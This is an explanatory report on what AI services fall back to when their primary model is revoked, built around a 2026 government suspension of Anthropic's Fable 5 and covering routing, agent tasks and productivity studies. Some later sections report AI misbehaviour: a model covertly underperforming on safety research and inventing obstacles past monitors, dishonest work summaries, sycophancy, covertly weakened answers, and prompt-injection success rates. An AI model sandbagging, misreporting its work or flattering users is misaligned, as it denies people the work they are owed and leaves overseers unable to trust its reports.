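# What an AI system should fall back to when its primary model is revoked

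## What revoking a model means and what a fallback is

A fallback is whatever carries on a service, or ends it safely, once the AI model behind it is gone. Most organisations that use large AI models need one because they do not hold a copy of the model. They send requests over the internet to a supplier such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, whose computers run the model and return its answers. The operator of such a service can therefore lose its primary model, the one it uses in normal operation, even when the model works perfectly. A model is revoked when someone withdraws the permission or the ability to use it, often with little notice.

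When the primary model is revoked, the operator can switch to an older model, another supplier's model, or a set of fixed rules, hand the work to a person, or stop the service in an orderly way. Which option makes sense depends on who revoked the model and why, how long it will be unavailable, and how much harm a gap in service would do.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released two versions of one underlying model. Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 went to the general public, with strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Fable 5 launched with a small fallback built in. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), requests on some topics went to the company's next most capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, in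 fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

Fable 5 stayed online for three days. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes the shutdown. On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had got past some of the model's safeguards, and at least five other companies also called. On Friday 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at the company told Axios that a caller at 1 pm Eastern Time gave it 90 minutes to take both versions down, citing a "national security threat" without describing it. The formal directive arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 pm.

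The directive concerned only foreigners. In a letter reprinted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, told Anthropic that "until further notice" it needed a licence before exporting either model to any destination or to any "foreign person" wherever located. Such an order also applies inside the United States, under a concept in export law called the "deemed export". According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, giving controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil may count as exporting it to that person's home country. The order covered a Canadian in Seattle on a temporary visa, as well as Anthropic's own foreign staff. Because it took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, the company switched both models off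 for everybody.

All of Anthropic's other models stayed available, including Opus 4.8, as Kahn (2026) noted that night in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. Customers therefore had an obvious fallback, and researchers later used the episode to study how moving to a less capable model affected productivity.

The government said it was concerned about the weakness in the safeguards and an "unacceptable risk" that the models would reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern. Reuters found the second concern in Lutnick's letter, and iTnews carried the report in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, said the administration imposed the controls reluctantly after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused its request to fix the problem or withdraw the model.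 Nolan (2026) reported in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that other officials called the controls a last resort.

Anthropic complied with the order but objected to it. The company said the reported weakness was narrow and had turned up only minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. It opposed recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users on such grounds, and said that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process with clear rules and a technical basis. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company. Lawyers also questioned the order's legal basis. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*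 (2026) points out that the department's own published opinions had not treated remote use of cloud software as an export, though the firm also finds a factual basis in the public record for the worry about foreign military intelligence. A customer with employees in Canada sued.

For an operator, the legal merits mattered less than how long the revocation would last, which nobody outside the administration knew. On 18 June, in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of Congress asked Lutnick what criteria he would use to restore access, on what timeline, and who would decide. An operator planning that week had to allow for the revocation lasting three more days or being permanent.

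Access returned in stages. On 26 June, a second letter from Lutnick allowed selected partners to use Mythos 5, but it did not cover Fable 5. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the number of partners at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The government lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 18 days offline by the count in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), from the law firm Spencer Fane. Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's clouds waited somewhat longer.

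The service behaved differently after it was restored. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, blocks the behaviour in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and it sends the requests it blocks to Opus 4.8. A careful operator therefore had to test both the move to a fallback in June and the move back in July.

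### Outages, retirements and silent degradation

Services lose models in other ways, and the remedies differ.

An outage is a technical failure that is usually short, and the same model comes back afterward. *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Went Down at the Same Time* (2026), a blog post from The AI Downside, reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok (the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI) all failed within roughly the same three hours on 3 September 2026. None of the companies gave a clear cause. The failure was partial, since Claude's Sonnet model kept working while the larger Opus returned errors. Many services can sensibly wait and retry during a three-hour outage, but that would have been a poor plan on 12 June.

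A scheduled retirement is the least disruptive case. The supplier announces a date in advance and names a successor, and the operator can run the two models side by side before switching. The old model does not return, but the operator has time to choose its replacement.

Silent degradation is the hardest to notice because the model still answers, only worse, and no error message triggers a switch. *Fable's return and fallout* records that some users reported a drop in performance days after Fable 5 came back. Users' impressions are weak evidence, and the stricter classifier may explain some of them, since it sent more requests to a less capable model. Anthropic promised to notify users when that happened, so those switches were visible. To detect degradation that comes without a notice, an operator has to run the same test tasks at intervals and compare the scores.

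Revocation is as sudden as an outage, may be as permanent as a retirement, and comes without a named successor. The forbidden model may still respond, so the operator may have to switch away from it deliberately and then keep the old route closed, whereas in an outage the broken connection forces the switch. After the June order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* to disable or reroute their connections to the suspended models, check whether a software vendor might keep sending requests to them, and record when access stopped and which substitute, if any, they used.

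### Who can revoke a model

Governments had revoked access to models before June. In February 2026 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. The company had refused contract terms allowing "any lawful purpose" because it wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In early March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which also barred defence contractors from using its models in government work. On 26 March a federal judge, Rita Lin, issued a preliminary injunction against the ban but delayed its effect for seven days so that the government could appeal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026). The models kept working throughout. In the European Union, the AI Office's enforcement powers over providers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026.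 They include restricting a model's availability on the market, according to *Model access is a supply chain* (2026), an essay by the software vendor Unless. In August the office used its powers only to request information.

**Suppliers** can end a contract. On 29 August 2026 OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, a coding tool whose maker SpaceX had bought. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms of service. It proposed a cut-off of 12 November, 75 days later, which was the longest notice the contract allowed. About a million people pay for Cursor, according to The AI Downside's *OpenAI Is Cutting Cursor Off From Its Models* (2026), and those who relied on OpenAI's models in it had to switch to rival models or connect their own OpenAI accounts. As with a retirement, OpenAI gave advance notice, but it was withdrawing the models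 from only one customer and offered no successor.

Operators can find a defect and act on it themselves. In late December 2025 the social network X let its users edit posted pictures with Grok, and people used the feature to make sexualised images of real people, some of whom appeared to be children. A campaign group estimated that the feature produced three million sexualised images in eleven days. X limited image generation to paying users around 9 January 2026 and announced technical restrictions on 14 January, according to Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026). This was narrower than a full revocation, because X restricted one function and left the model running, and it was not clear that this was enough.

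Courts can step in when a company's own measures fall short. On 26 March 2026, the Amsterdam court held that X and its sister company X.AI had not shown their safeguards to be effective. It prohibited X from offering Grok on its platform for as long as Grok could still produce the illegal images, with a penalty of €100,000 a day up to €10 million (Golunova, *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*, 2026). Courts can also restrict a single user's access, as in April 2026, when a California judge required OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account locked until a further hearing (Bloomberg Government, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, 2026).

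### Why the reason matters

The reason for a revocation determines which substitutes remain available. Lutnick's June letter named two models, so an operator who moved to Opus 4.8 broke no rule. The February ban covered everything Anthropic made, so a federal agency that had prepared an older Claude model as the fallback for a newer one would have lost both on the same day. OpenAI's decision on Cursor likewise covered all of OpenAI's models. The Amsterdam order applied to what Grok could be made to produce, so switching to an older version with the same weakness would not have avoided the order.

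A safety defect is harder to reason about than a legal order because other models may share it. The June case shows that the choice of fallback can depend on the exact complaint. An administration official told Axios that other models did not worry the government because none surpassed the bar that Mythos had set. On that view, weaker models are acceptable substitutes. But Anthropic later tested eight other models, from its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and every one could reproduce the central demonstration in Amazon's report. Anthropic offered this as proof that Fable 5 had added no special danger. An operator could also conclude that a regulator who objected to the behaviour itself would have had grounds to object to all eight as fallbacks. Whether substitutes generally share the faults of the models they replace has to be measured.

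Operators could not have settled the point on the evening of 12 June, because Anthropic said that the directive gave no specific details of the concern. A rival's newest model was not certain to stay available either. Later that month, the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. An operator who does not know why a model was revoked has to assume that the revocation might widen, and so has reason to keep at least one fallback that depends on neither the same supplier nor a model of the same power.

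### The kinds of fallback

Five kinds of replacement are available, and most real systems combine several.

- An earlier or lower-tier model from the same supplier, such as Opus 4.8 in June 2026. It needs the fewest changes to the surrounding software.
- A smaller model that the operator runs on its own machines, or a model from a different supplier. Either can survive the loss of the first supplier.
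- A rule-based controller, which is ordinary software that follows fixed instructions. It does less, but engineers can check in advance what it will do.
- A human who takes over the task.
- A safe stop, in which the service ends in an orderly way.

The last of these needs a safe state, a condition in which the system can remain without causing harm. For a self-driving car, that might be standing still off the road. For a program that summarises documents, showing an error message is enough. Engineers call a system fail-safe if it stops safely when it loses a part. A fail-operational system has to keep working because stopping is dangerous, as it would be for an aircraft's flight controls at altitude. An operator needs to know which sort of service it runs before it compares models, since only a fail-safe service can end its list of fallbacks with a stop.

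A degraded mode is a defined way of operating, between normal service and a stop, with less capability or fewer protections than normal. For example, a customer-service system has a degraded mode if its designers decided beforehand that, when the primary model is lost, a weaker model may answer questions about opening hours while staff handle refunds. If the weaker model just takes over every question without such a plan, the service has got worse but is not in a degraded mode.

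### A fallback chain at a solar telescope

A fallback chain is an ordered list of fallbacks, each used when the one before it is unavailable. Engineers at China's National Astronomical Observatories built one for JW-ASTClaw, a system that has used a large language model since April 2026 to plan observations for a solar telescope at the Ganyu station on the Chinese coast. *JW-ASTClaw* (Tong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels, designed for remote stations with unreliable network connections.

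| Level | What makes the decisions | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A remote language model, MiniMax M2.7 | Normal operation: the model weighs reports on cloud, image quality and solar activity |
| 1 | A local language model, Qwen3.6-27B | The programs that analyse the images send plain data summaries, without a language model's advice |
| 2 | The telescope's original rule-based system | It can tell only clear sky from cloudy, and has no flare detection or image-quality checks |
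| 3 | A human observer | Manual observation |

A monitoring program probes the remote model continually. If three probes in a row fail, each after a five-second timeout, the system drops to Level 1 within 60 seconds, without a restart. One successful call restores Level 0. The system logs the time of each switch, so staff can reconstruct which level was active for each decision.

Level 1, the local model, is the doubtful part of the design. Tong and colleagues had not benchmarked it against the remote model because the station did not yet have the graphics hardware it needs. They nonetheless write that the design keeps the telescope from ever becoming less capable than its old automation. Their argument is good for safety, because every command, whichever model produced it, has to pass checks in the telescope's software and electronics before anything moves, and mechanical stops back up those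 checks. The argument is weaker for the quality of observations. The rule-based system takes over when the local model fails, but the monitor cannot detect a local model that runs smoothly while choosing poor observations. Until someone measures its choices, Level 1 could be worse than the level below it. This will matter more in production, when the team plans to cut the telescope off from outside networks altogether and the untested local model would become the primary.

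The trigger also fits one kind of loss much better than the others. Three failed probes are good evidence of a dropped connection, which is the fault the designers had in mind. If the remote model had been Fable 5 on the night of 12 June, the probes would have failed and the chain would have worked. But a federal agency under the February ban would have seen no failed probes, because Claude kept answering. The rule that one successful call restores normal operation would even work against an operator in that position, because it would reconnect the service to a model the operator no longer had permission to use. The probes would also miss silent degradation, because a degraded model still answers. To cover revocation, a chain of this design would need a second trigger that a person can set by hand and that stays set however well the old model responds.

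## Falling back to an earlier or lower-tier model from the same supplier

The easiest fallback to set up is usually another model from the same supplier. The operator keeps its contract, its account and most of its code, and changes the model name in each request. For this reason, Opus 4.8 was the obvious choice when Fable 5 went offline in June 2026. But the substitute may respond differently to the same instructions, has no access to some of the earlier work, and has different strengths and safeguards.

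### From the failed call to the substitute

The switch begins when a request fails and the software has to work out why. A retired Claude model returns a "not found" error, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. Requests to Fable 5 also returned errors during the June suspension, the newsletter Claude Marketplaces reported. An overloaded model returns an error too, but in that case waiting makes sense. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, retries temporary failures up to ten times, with growing pauses, before reporting a problem, according to Anthropic's documentation.

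Next, the router, which is the software that decides which model receives each request, picks the substitute. *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* (Spiro, 2026), a post on the content-management software company Cosmic's own blog, describes how the company did this in June. Cosmic's rule was to use the best available model from the same provider, so it moved every customer's agent from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, and customers did not have to change anything. The post reports no downtime and no higher bills, since Opus 4.8 costs less.

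When GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 in its Copilot coding assistant, it instead let users choose a replacement, telling them that Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 still worked. Cursor substitutes its own model, Composer 2.5 Fast, whenever the selected model is unavailable, and users cannot fully disable this, according to a reply in the forum thread *Fable 5 selection switches to Composer and re-enables Composer model*. Someone who had chosen Claude in Cursor could therefore end up on a different supplier's model, so it helps to find out in advance what a tool substitutes.

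The router then sends the substitute the same prompt and the same tool definitions, which describe the actions a model may request, such as searching a database or editing a file.

### Fable 5's built-in routing

Fable 5 already came with a router, but Anthropic built it to prevent misuse. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains how it worked on launch day. Classifiers checked every request for offensive hacking, biology, and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. When a classifier blocked a request, the API (the interface customers' programs use to reach the model) could pass it to Opus 4.8. Anthropic sets each model's safeguards according to its capability, so a weaker model may answer questions that a stronger one may not. The classifiers were deliberately cautious, so some harmless technical work also went to the weaker model.

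According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, Fable models now pass flagged requests about biology and AI development to Opus 5, and those about offensive hacking to Opus 4.8. Attempts to extract the model's reasoning get no answer from any model. The classifiers also read files, search results and stored memory, so text the user didn't write can trigger a switch. Anthropic's own apps switch automatically and label each answer with the model that produced it. API customers have to turn on the fallback in every request.

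*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that, at launch, Fable 5 also gave deliberately weakened answers to some requests about developing advanced AI, without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this affected about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers objected strongly, and within about a day the company apologised and said it would make the restriction visible. Users who can see that they have been switched to another model can rephrase the request or take it elsewhere, but they have no reason to do either if they don't know the answer was weakened.

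The built-in routing did not protect anyone from losing Fable 5. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* specifies that the routing switches models only when a classifier refuses a request, and that errors go straight back to the customer. On the night of 12 June, a program with the feature turned on could therefore have received nothing but errors, unless its operator had also written a rule for handling them.

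The fallback model may also lack capacity. If the customer has used up its allowance for that model, or the model is overloaded, the API returns the original refusal. An operator who had bought only enough Opus 4.8 capacity for the few sessions that normally fell back from Fable 5 would have had far too little when every session needed it.

### Half-finished agent tasks

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, calling tools as it goes. If the primary model is revoked partway through, the operator has to decide whether the substitute should continue the task, restart it or drop it.

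The main danger in continuing an interrupted task is repeating an action that has already been carried out. If the connection breaks after an agent sends a payment but before the software records the result, a router that just repeats the request could send the payment again. For this reason, Claude Code does not re-run a request that fails after the model has completed a tool call. It keeps the finished part of the response, runs any complete tool calls and continues from their results. OpenClaw, a framework for running agents, continues from the saved transcript and has the agent check what happened to an interrupted action before repeating it. This check depends on the judgement of the model now running the agent, which after a fallback is often weaker than the original.

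Opus 4.8 also cannot read Fable 5's reasoning; only other Fable and Mythos models can. Recent Claude models reason in writing before they act, and the customer's program sends that reasoning back with later requests so that the model can build on it. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the API drops any reasoning the new model cannot read, and the request still succeeds. Opus 4.8 therefore continues from the visible messages and tool results, which might show that the agent tried a repair and undid it, but not why.

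According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, a conversation keeps its reasoning when it moves from Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2, but loses it when it moves from Fable 5.2 to any earlier model. Fable 5.2 can read its own reasoning again when the conversation returns, provided the program has kept the full history and hasn't edited it. On recent models, changing the instructions or the tool list partway through a conversation can cause an error once the primary is back, so an operator who adapts the prompt to suit the substitute may be unable to return the conversation to the primary.

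Large jobs often run several agents at once. Bricken and colleagues warn that each agent's requests need their own fallback setting, and that when a classifier blocks one agent, only that agent moves to Opus 4.8. A single job can therefore contain work from two models.

Restarting is often simpler for short tasks and for tasks that only read and draft. Cosmic recommends agents that run on a schedule. If one run loses its model, the failure is logged and the next run starts afresh. If a task has already sent emails or changed a database, someone has to check what it did before either model continues.

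### Recording which model answered

After a switch, the operator needs to know which model handled each request. The model name in the request is unreliable because Anthropic's API may send later requests in the same conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour, without marking a new switch. Bricken and colleagues recommend reading the usage record attached to each response, which lists every model that ran. The operator also needs to count refusals separately, because the API returns them as successful responses and error counts don't include them.

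Researchers who test models have the same problem, since an evaluation of Fable 5 could include answers from Opus 4.8. The UK AI Security Institute's *Fallbacks* describes how its evaluation tool, Inspect, records which model produced each answer.

A good log also records which customers never switched back. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, Cosmic kept the agents it had moved to Opus 4.8 on that model until customers changed the setting themselves. This avoided a second sudden change, but customers who missed the notice were left with Opus 4.8 as their new primary model.

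### What breaks when the model changes

Operators tune prompts by trial and error, so a prompt may depend on how one particular model behaves. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of prompts, such as spacing and punctuation, and found that one model's accuracy varied by up to 76 percentage points. How well a format worked for one model was only weakly related to how well it worked for another. The models were small and are now old, so the size of the effect is probably different in current ones, but the result is a good reason to test a prompt on the substitute.

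GitLab, which runs a software development platform, plans for one to two weeks for a simple change between models from the same provider and one to two months for a complex one, according to its *Model Migration Process*, though it notes that some migrations could go faster. Staff look for cases where the new model did not follow instructions, rewrite the prompt, test it, and release it to a small share of users first. Even the step from Claude 3.5 to Claude 3.7 needed a new major version of a prompt. Anthropic's customers had almost no warning on 12 June. To switch that fast, an operator has to do this work beforehand and keep a tested prompt for each model in its fallback chain.

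Settings and output formats that work on one model can fail outright on another. Many programs need answers in a fixed format and get them by forcing the model to call a particular tool. According to OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models, Fable 5.1 rejects forced tool calls, although Fable 5 prompts should otherwise work on it unchanged. Going back to an older model can also cause failures, because it may lack a feature that the program has come to use. For its built-in routing, Anthropic's API rejects a request at the start if any of the listed fallback models could not handle it. This is inconvenient, but the operator learns about the problem while the primary model is still working.

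Context length, the amount of text a model can take in at once, is hard to compare across models because it is measured in tokens, or word fragments, and models split text into tokens differently. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* gives that model's limit as a million tokens. Claude Marketplaces (2026) reports that the same text takes about 30% more tokens in Sonnet 5 than in its predecessor. A conversation that filled 80% of the predecessor's context would therefore need 104% of a context of the same size in Sonnet 5. Claude Code condenses conversations that no longer fit, which loses detail.

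A substitute can also fail on individual cases that the primary handled correctly, and average scores don't show this. Suppose the primary passes 90 of 100 test cases and the substitute passes 88. The substitute may have failed just two of the 90 that the primary passed, or it may have failed twelve of them and passed all ten that the primary missed. With twelve new failures, many more users would notice the change. The operator can only tell these situations apart by comparing the two models' answers case by case.

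### What developers lost when Fable 5 went away

Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, used the June suspension as a natural experiment, because the government's order changed which model developers could use while the developers and their projects stayed the same. Fable 5 had scored 80.0% on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of programming problems from real software projects, and Opus 4.8 had scored 69.2%. Hua examined whether this 10.8-point gap led to a difference in how much work developers finished.

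The study measured pull requests on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. A pull request is a proposed change to a project, and merging it adds the change to the project's code. Claude Code can credit the model that helped with a change, which let Hua identify 297 developers who had used Fable 5 during the three days it was available. The control group was 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never credited Fable 5. Hua checked whether each pull request was merged within seven days.

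The study has a difference-in-differences design, which compares how one group changed with how another group changed over the same dates. If merging slowed for everyone during a holiday, for example, the slowdown would cancel out. In simpler notation, Hua's equation is:

$$M_{id} = a_i + c_d + b_1\,\text{Before}_{id} + b_2\,\text{First}_{id} + b_3\,\text{Return}_{id} + e_{id}$$

$M_{id}$ is 1 if a pull request that developer $i$ opened on day $d$ was merged within seven days, and 0 otherwise. $a_i$ accounts for each developer's usual merge rate, $c_d$ for anything that affected everyone on a given day, and $e_{id}$ for chance. Before, First and Return mark the Fable 5 users' pull requests before the model's release, during its first three days and after its return, with the suspension as the baseline. The effect of having Fable 5 is the average of the coefficients for the two periods when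 it was available, $(b_2 + b_3)/2$.

That effect was 1.4 percentage points in Fable 5's favour (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3), which is consistent with no effect or a modest gain. Developers used Fable 5 for only some of their pull requests when they had it, and Hua estimated a gain of 2.7 points (−2.6 to +8.0) for each one that did use it. The developers also did not slow down during the suspension. They opened an average of 4.8 pull requests a day before the release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards.

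Hua then examined five ordinary upgrades between successive Claude models in 2026, covering 1,208 developers and 15,442 pull requests. The newer models scored about 5 to 18 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro. After developers switched, their merge rate changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2). Because the developers chose to upgrade, this comparison is weaker evidence of cause, but its estimate is more precise and makes a large gain in merge rate unlikely.

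Another user, the blogger thezvi, wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* after the suspension that "the world was briefly smarter, and now it is again stupider." Both accounts could be right, because a better model might improve much that merge rates don't measure.

The merge rate had little room to rise, because Fable 5 users merged between 90.5% and 94.6% of their pull requests in every period. About 8% stayed unmerged during the suspension, so a true gain of 4.3 points, which is consistent with the data, would have cut that share by about half. Hua also counted pull requests merged within an hour, where there was more room to improve, and found no change, but the interval ran from −5.8 to +5.8.

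Developers also mostly judged their own work. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, developers merged 95% of their own, and 90% had no approval from anybody else. A merge shows that the developer was satisfied, but the merge rate would not show whether Opus 4.8 needed an extra hour of corrections or left a fault that surfaced months later.

The group had only three days to come to depend on Fable 5 before losing access to it. A team that had used it for its hardest problems for six months might have lost much more. The period after the model's return was also unusual because it included a US holiday, the release of Sonnet 5 and a temporary limit on subscribers' use of Fable 5. Only 26.9% of the group's pull requests named Fable 5 in that period, compared with 82.3% in the model's first three days.

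Hua could also identify the model only for the roughly 1% of merged Claude Code pull requests that named one in their description. During the suspension, the estimate used about 7% of the former Fable 5 users' pull requests, and some of these users may have moved difficult tasks to another company's tools. When Hua repeated the analysis on all their pull requests, the difference was 0.5 points (−2.3 to +3.3), though Fable 5 had written so few of these that any effect would have been hard to see. Together, the results are good evidence that falling back to Opus 4.8 for a few weeks caused little loss of completed everyday coding, but weak evidence about quality, time saved or very hard tasks.

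### Work near the primary's limit

Results are very different on the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025), which introduced the benchmark, reported that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported success rates of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for Opus 5.5. An operator that fell back from Fable 5.2 to Opus 5.5 on this kind of work would lose about half of its successful projects.

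The two findings are consistent because a fallback loses only the tasks that the primary model can do and the substitute cannot. Switching makes no difference on tasks that both models can do or that neither can. Everyday pull requests include few tasks that only the primary can do, since developers using either model merged more than nine in ten of their pull requests, while freelance projects include many.

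The two comparisons used different models, so the type of work may not fully explain the difference. But the loss also varied with the type of work for a single pair of models, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. In Hua's study, the loss from using Opus 4.8 was barely measurable in daily work. In a coding benchmark called FrontierCode, however, Opus 4.8 solved less than half as many of the hardest tasks as Fable 5 (13.4% against 29.3%), according to figures that Digital Applied (2026) collected from Anthropic's Fable 5 system card.

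Hua similarly suggests that merge rates stayed flat because developers mostly hand over tasks that the older model could already do. Hua cites a survey of 132 engineers and researchers at Anthropic in which more than half said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work. Pull request descriptions also showed no sign that developers had moved on to harder tasks after an upgrade. Another possible explanation, Hua suggests, is that the benchmarks fail to represent real work, which often involves vague requests and revisions after review.

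Safeguards can also shrink a model's measured lead. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of difficult command-line tasks, Fable 5 beat Opus 4.8 by only 1.6 points. Hua attributes the small gap largely to the built-in routing, which switched one in five of Fable 5's runs to Opus 4.8 after a safety refusal. An operator whose work often triggers the safety classifiers already relies on the fallback model for much of it, and so would lose less if the primary model were revoked.

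A lower-tier model is not always weaker. Opus 5, released in July 2026, matched or beat Fable 5 on many evaluations at half the price, though it held back on hacking and biology (thezvi, *Claude Opus 5*). The best fallback in June was no longer the best in August, so operators need to revisit their choice with each release. To estimate how much performance it would lose, an operator could run the substitute on the hardest tenth of its recent jobs, since an average over all jobs would hide the difference.

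### Whether the fallback is as safe as the primary

Losing a model may also mean losing some protection against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page, and the model follows them. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2.8% against Fable 5. Digital Applied collected figures from a separate test of coding agents, in which the rates were 2.09% for Opus 4.8 and 0.41% for Fable 5. An agent that moved from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 on 12 June therefore became about twice as easy to hijack by the first measure and five times as easy by the second. Restricting what the agent could do at the same time would have been sensible. By late July the problem had gone, because attackers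 succeeded only 2.0% of the time against the newer Opus 5.

Falling back to a lower tier adds its own risks. According to Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 5, which reports the model's tests at release, Sonnet 5 behaves better than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures of alignment but worse than recent Opus and Mythos models. It refuses malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refuses more harmless ones. In a test of how honestly models summarise coding work, 65.2% of Sonnet 4.6's summaries were dishonest, compared with 4.6% for the new model that Anthropic released as Fable 5, according to Digital Applied. The high rate probably reflects a test designed to provoke dishonesty. Even so, Sonnet 4.6 was one of the models that Copilot users could turn to on 12 June, and anyone relying on an agent's own account of its work would have had good reason to avoid it.

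Newer models can be less safe in some respects, however. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 reports that the model had got worse at some conversations about suicide and self-harm. The company largely fixed this by changing the standing instructions on its own website, claude.ai. Businesses that reached Fable 5 through the API did not automatically get those instructions, so a helpline using the API might have been safer with Opus 4.8. Anthropic's card for Opus 5 reports that the model gave fewer poor answers than Opus 4.8 on election integrity, but gave more detail than was desirable in some conversations about reducing harm.

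The newer version can also do worse at ordinary tasks. In most of the upgrades that Hua studied, the share of pull requests that failed automated checks did not clearly change, but it rose by 5.4 percentage points (1.1 to 9.7) after the move from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8. Chance may explain this rise, since it was one result among several, but an operator who saw a similar rise in its own work would have a reason to return to the earlier version.

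In April 2025, OpenAI went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It had finished releasing an update on 25 April, and users soon found the new version sycophantic. It flattered them and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI traced the problem partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update had done well in the usual tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers had felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

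OpenAI first adjusted the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The rollback worked well because the older version had been in service only days before, and its behaviour was familiar. A model that had been out of use for a year would be riskier because its safety tests would not cover newer attacks.

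*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) describes a less obvious fault, which OpenAI found in November 2026. Its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research, and about 16% when OpenAI presented it as capabilities research. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts about the tasks. It thought openly refusing many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors, would arguably have been right. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

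This is a reason for a safety research team to consider the older model even while the newer one is available. The absence of a gap does not prove that GPT-5.6 Sol would have completed more of the work, since a weaker model can be consistent and still solve fewer problems. But its failures would be easier to interpret, because the team would not have to wonder whether it had held back.

### How long an earlier model stays available

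An earlier model can serve as a fallback only while the supplier still runs it. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. On 23 November 2026, for example, it announced that it would retire Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027, exactly 60 days later. It also publishes an earliest expected retirement date for each current model, usually a year after release. For Opus 4.8, that date is 28 May 2027.

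Companies that resell access to models set their own retirement dates, which can be much earlier than the supplier's. On 3 September 2026, GitHub announced that Copilot would drop Opus 4.7 on 2 October, 29 days later. The *Scheduled for Retirement* page of T-Systems, a German IT company, lists three Claude models for retirement on 30 November. One of them, Opus 5, had been out for only four months.

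| Model | Earliest retirement by Anthropic | Retirement by a reseller |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2027 | 2 October 2026 (GitHub Copilot) |
| Fable 5 | 9 June 2027 | 30 November 2026 (T-Systems) |
| Sonnet 5 | 30 June 2027 | 30 November 2026 (T-Systems) |
| Opus 5 | 24 July 2027 | 30 November 2026 (T-Systems) |

GitLab aims to finish replacing a model two to four weeks before the supplier's cut-off. With 60 days' notice, that leaves 32 to 46 days for the work, which is enough for a simple change and perhaps for a complex one. With 29 days' notice, it leaves 1 to 15 days.

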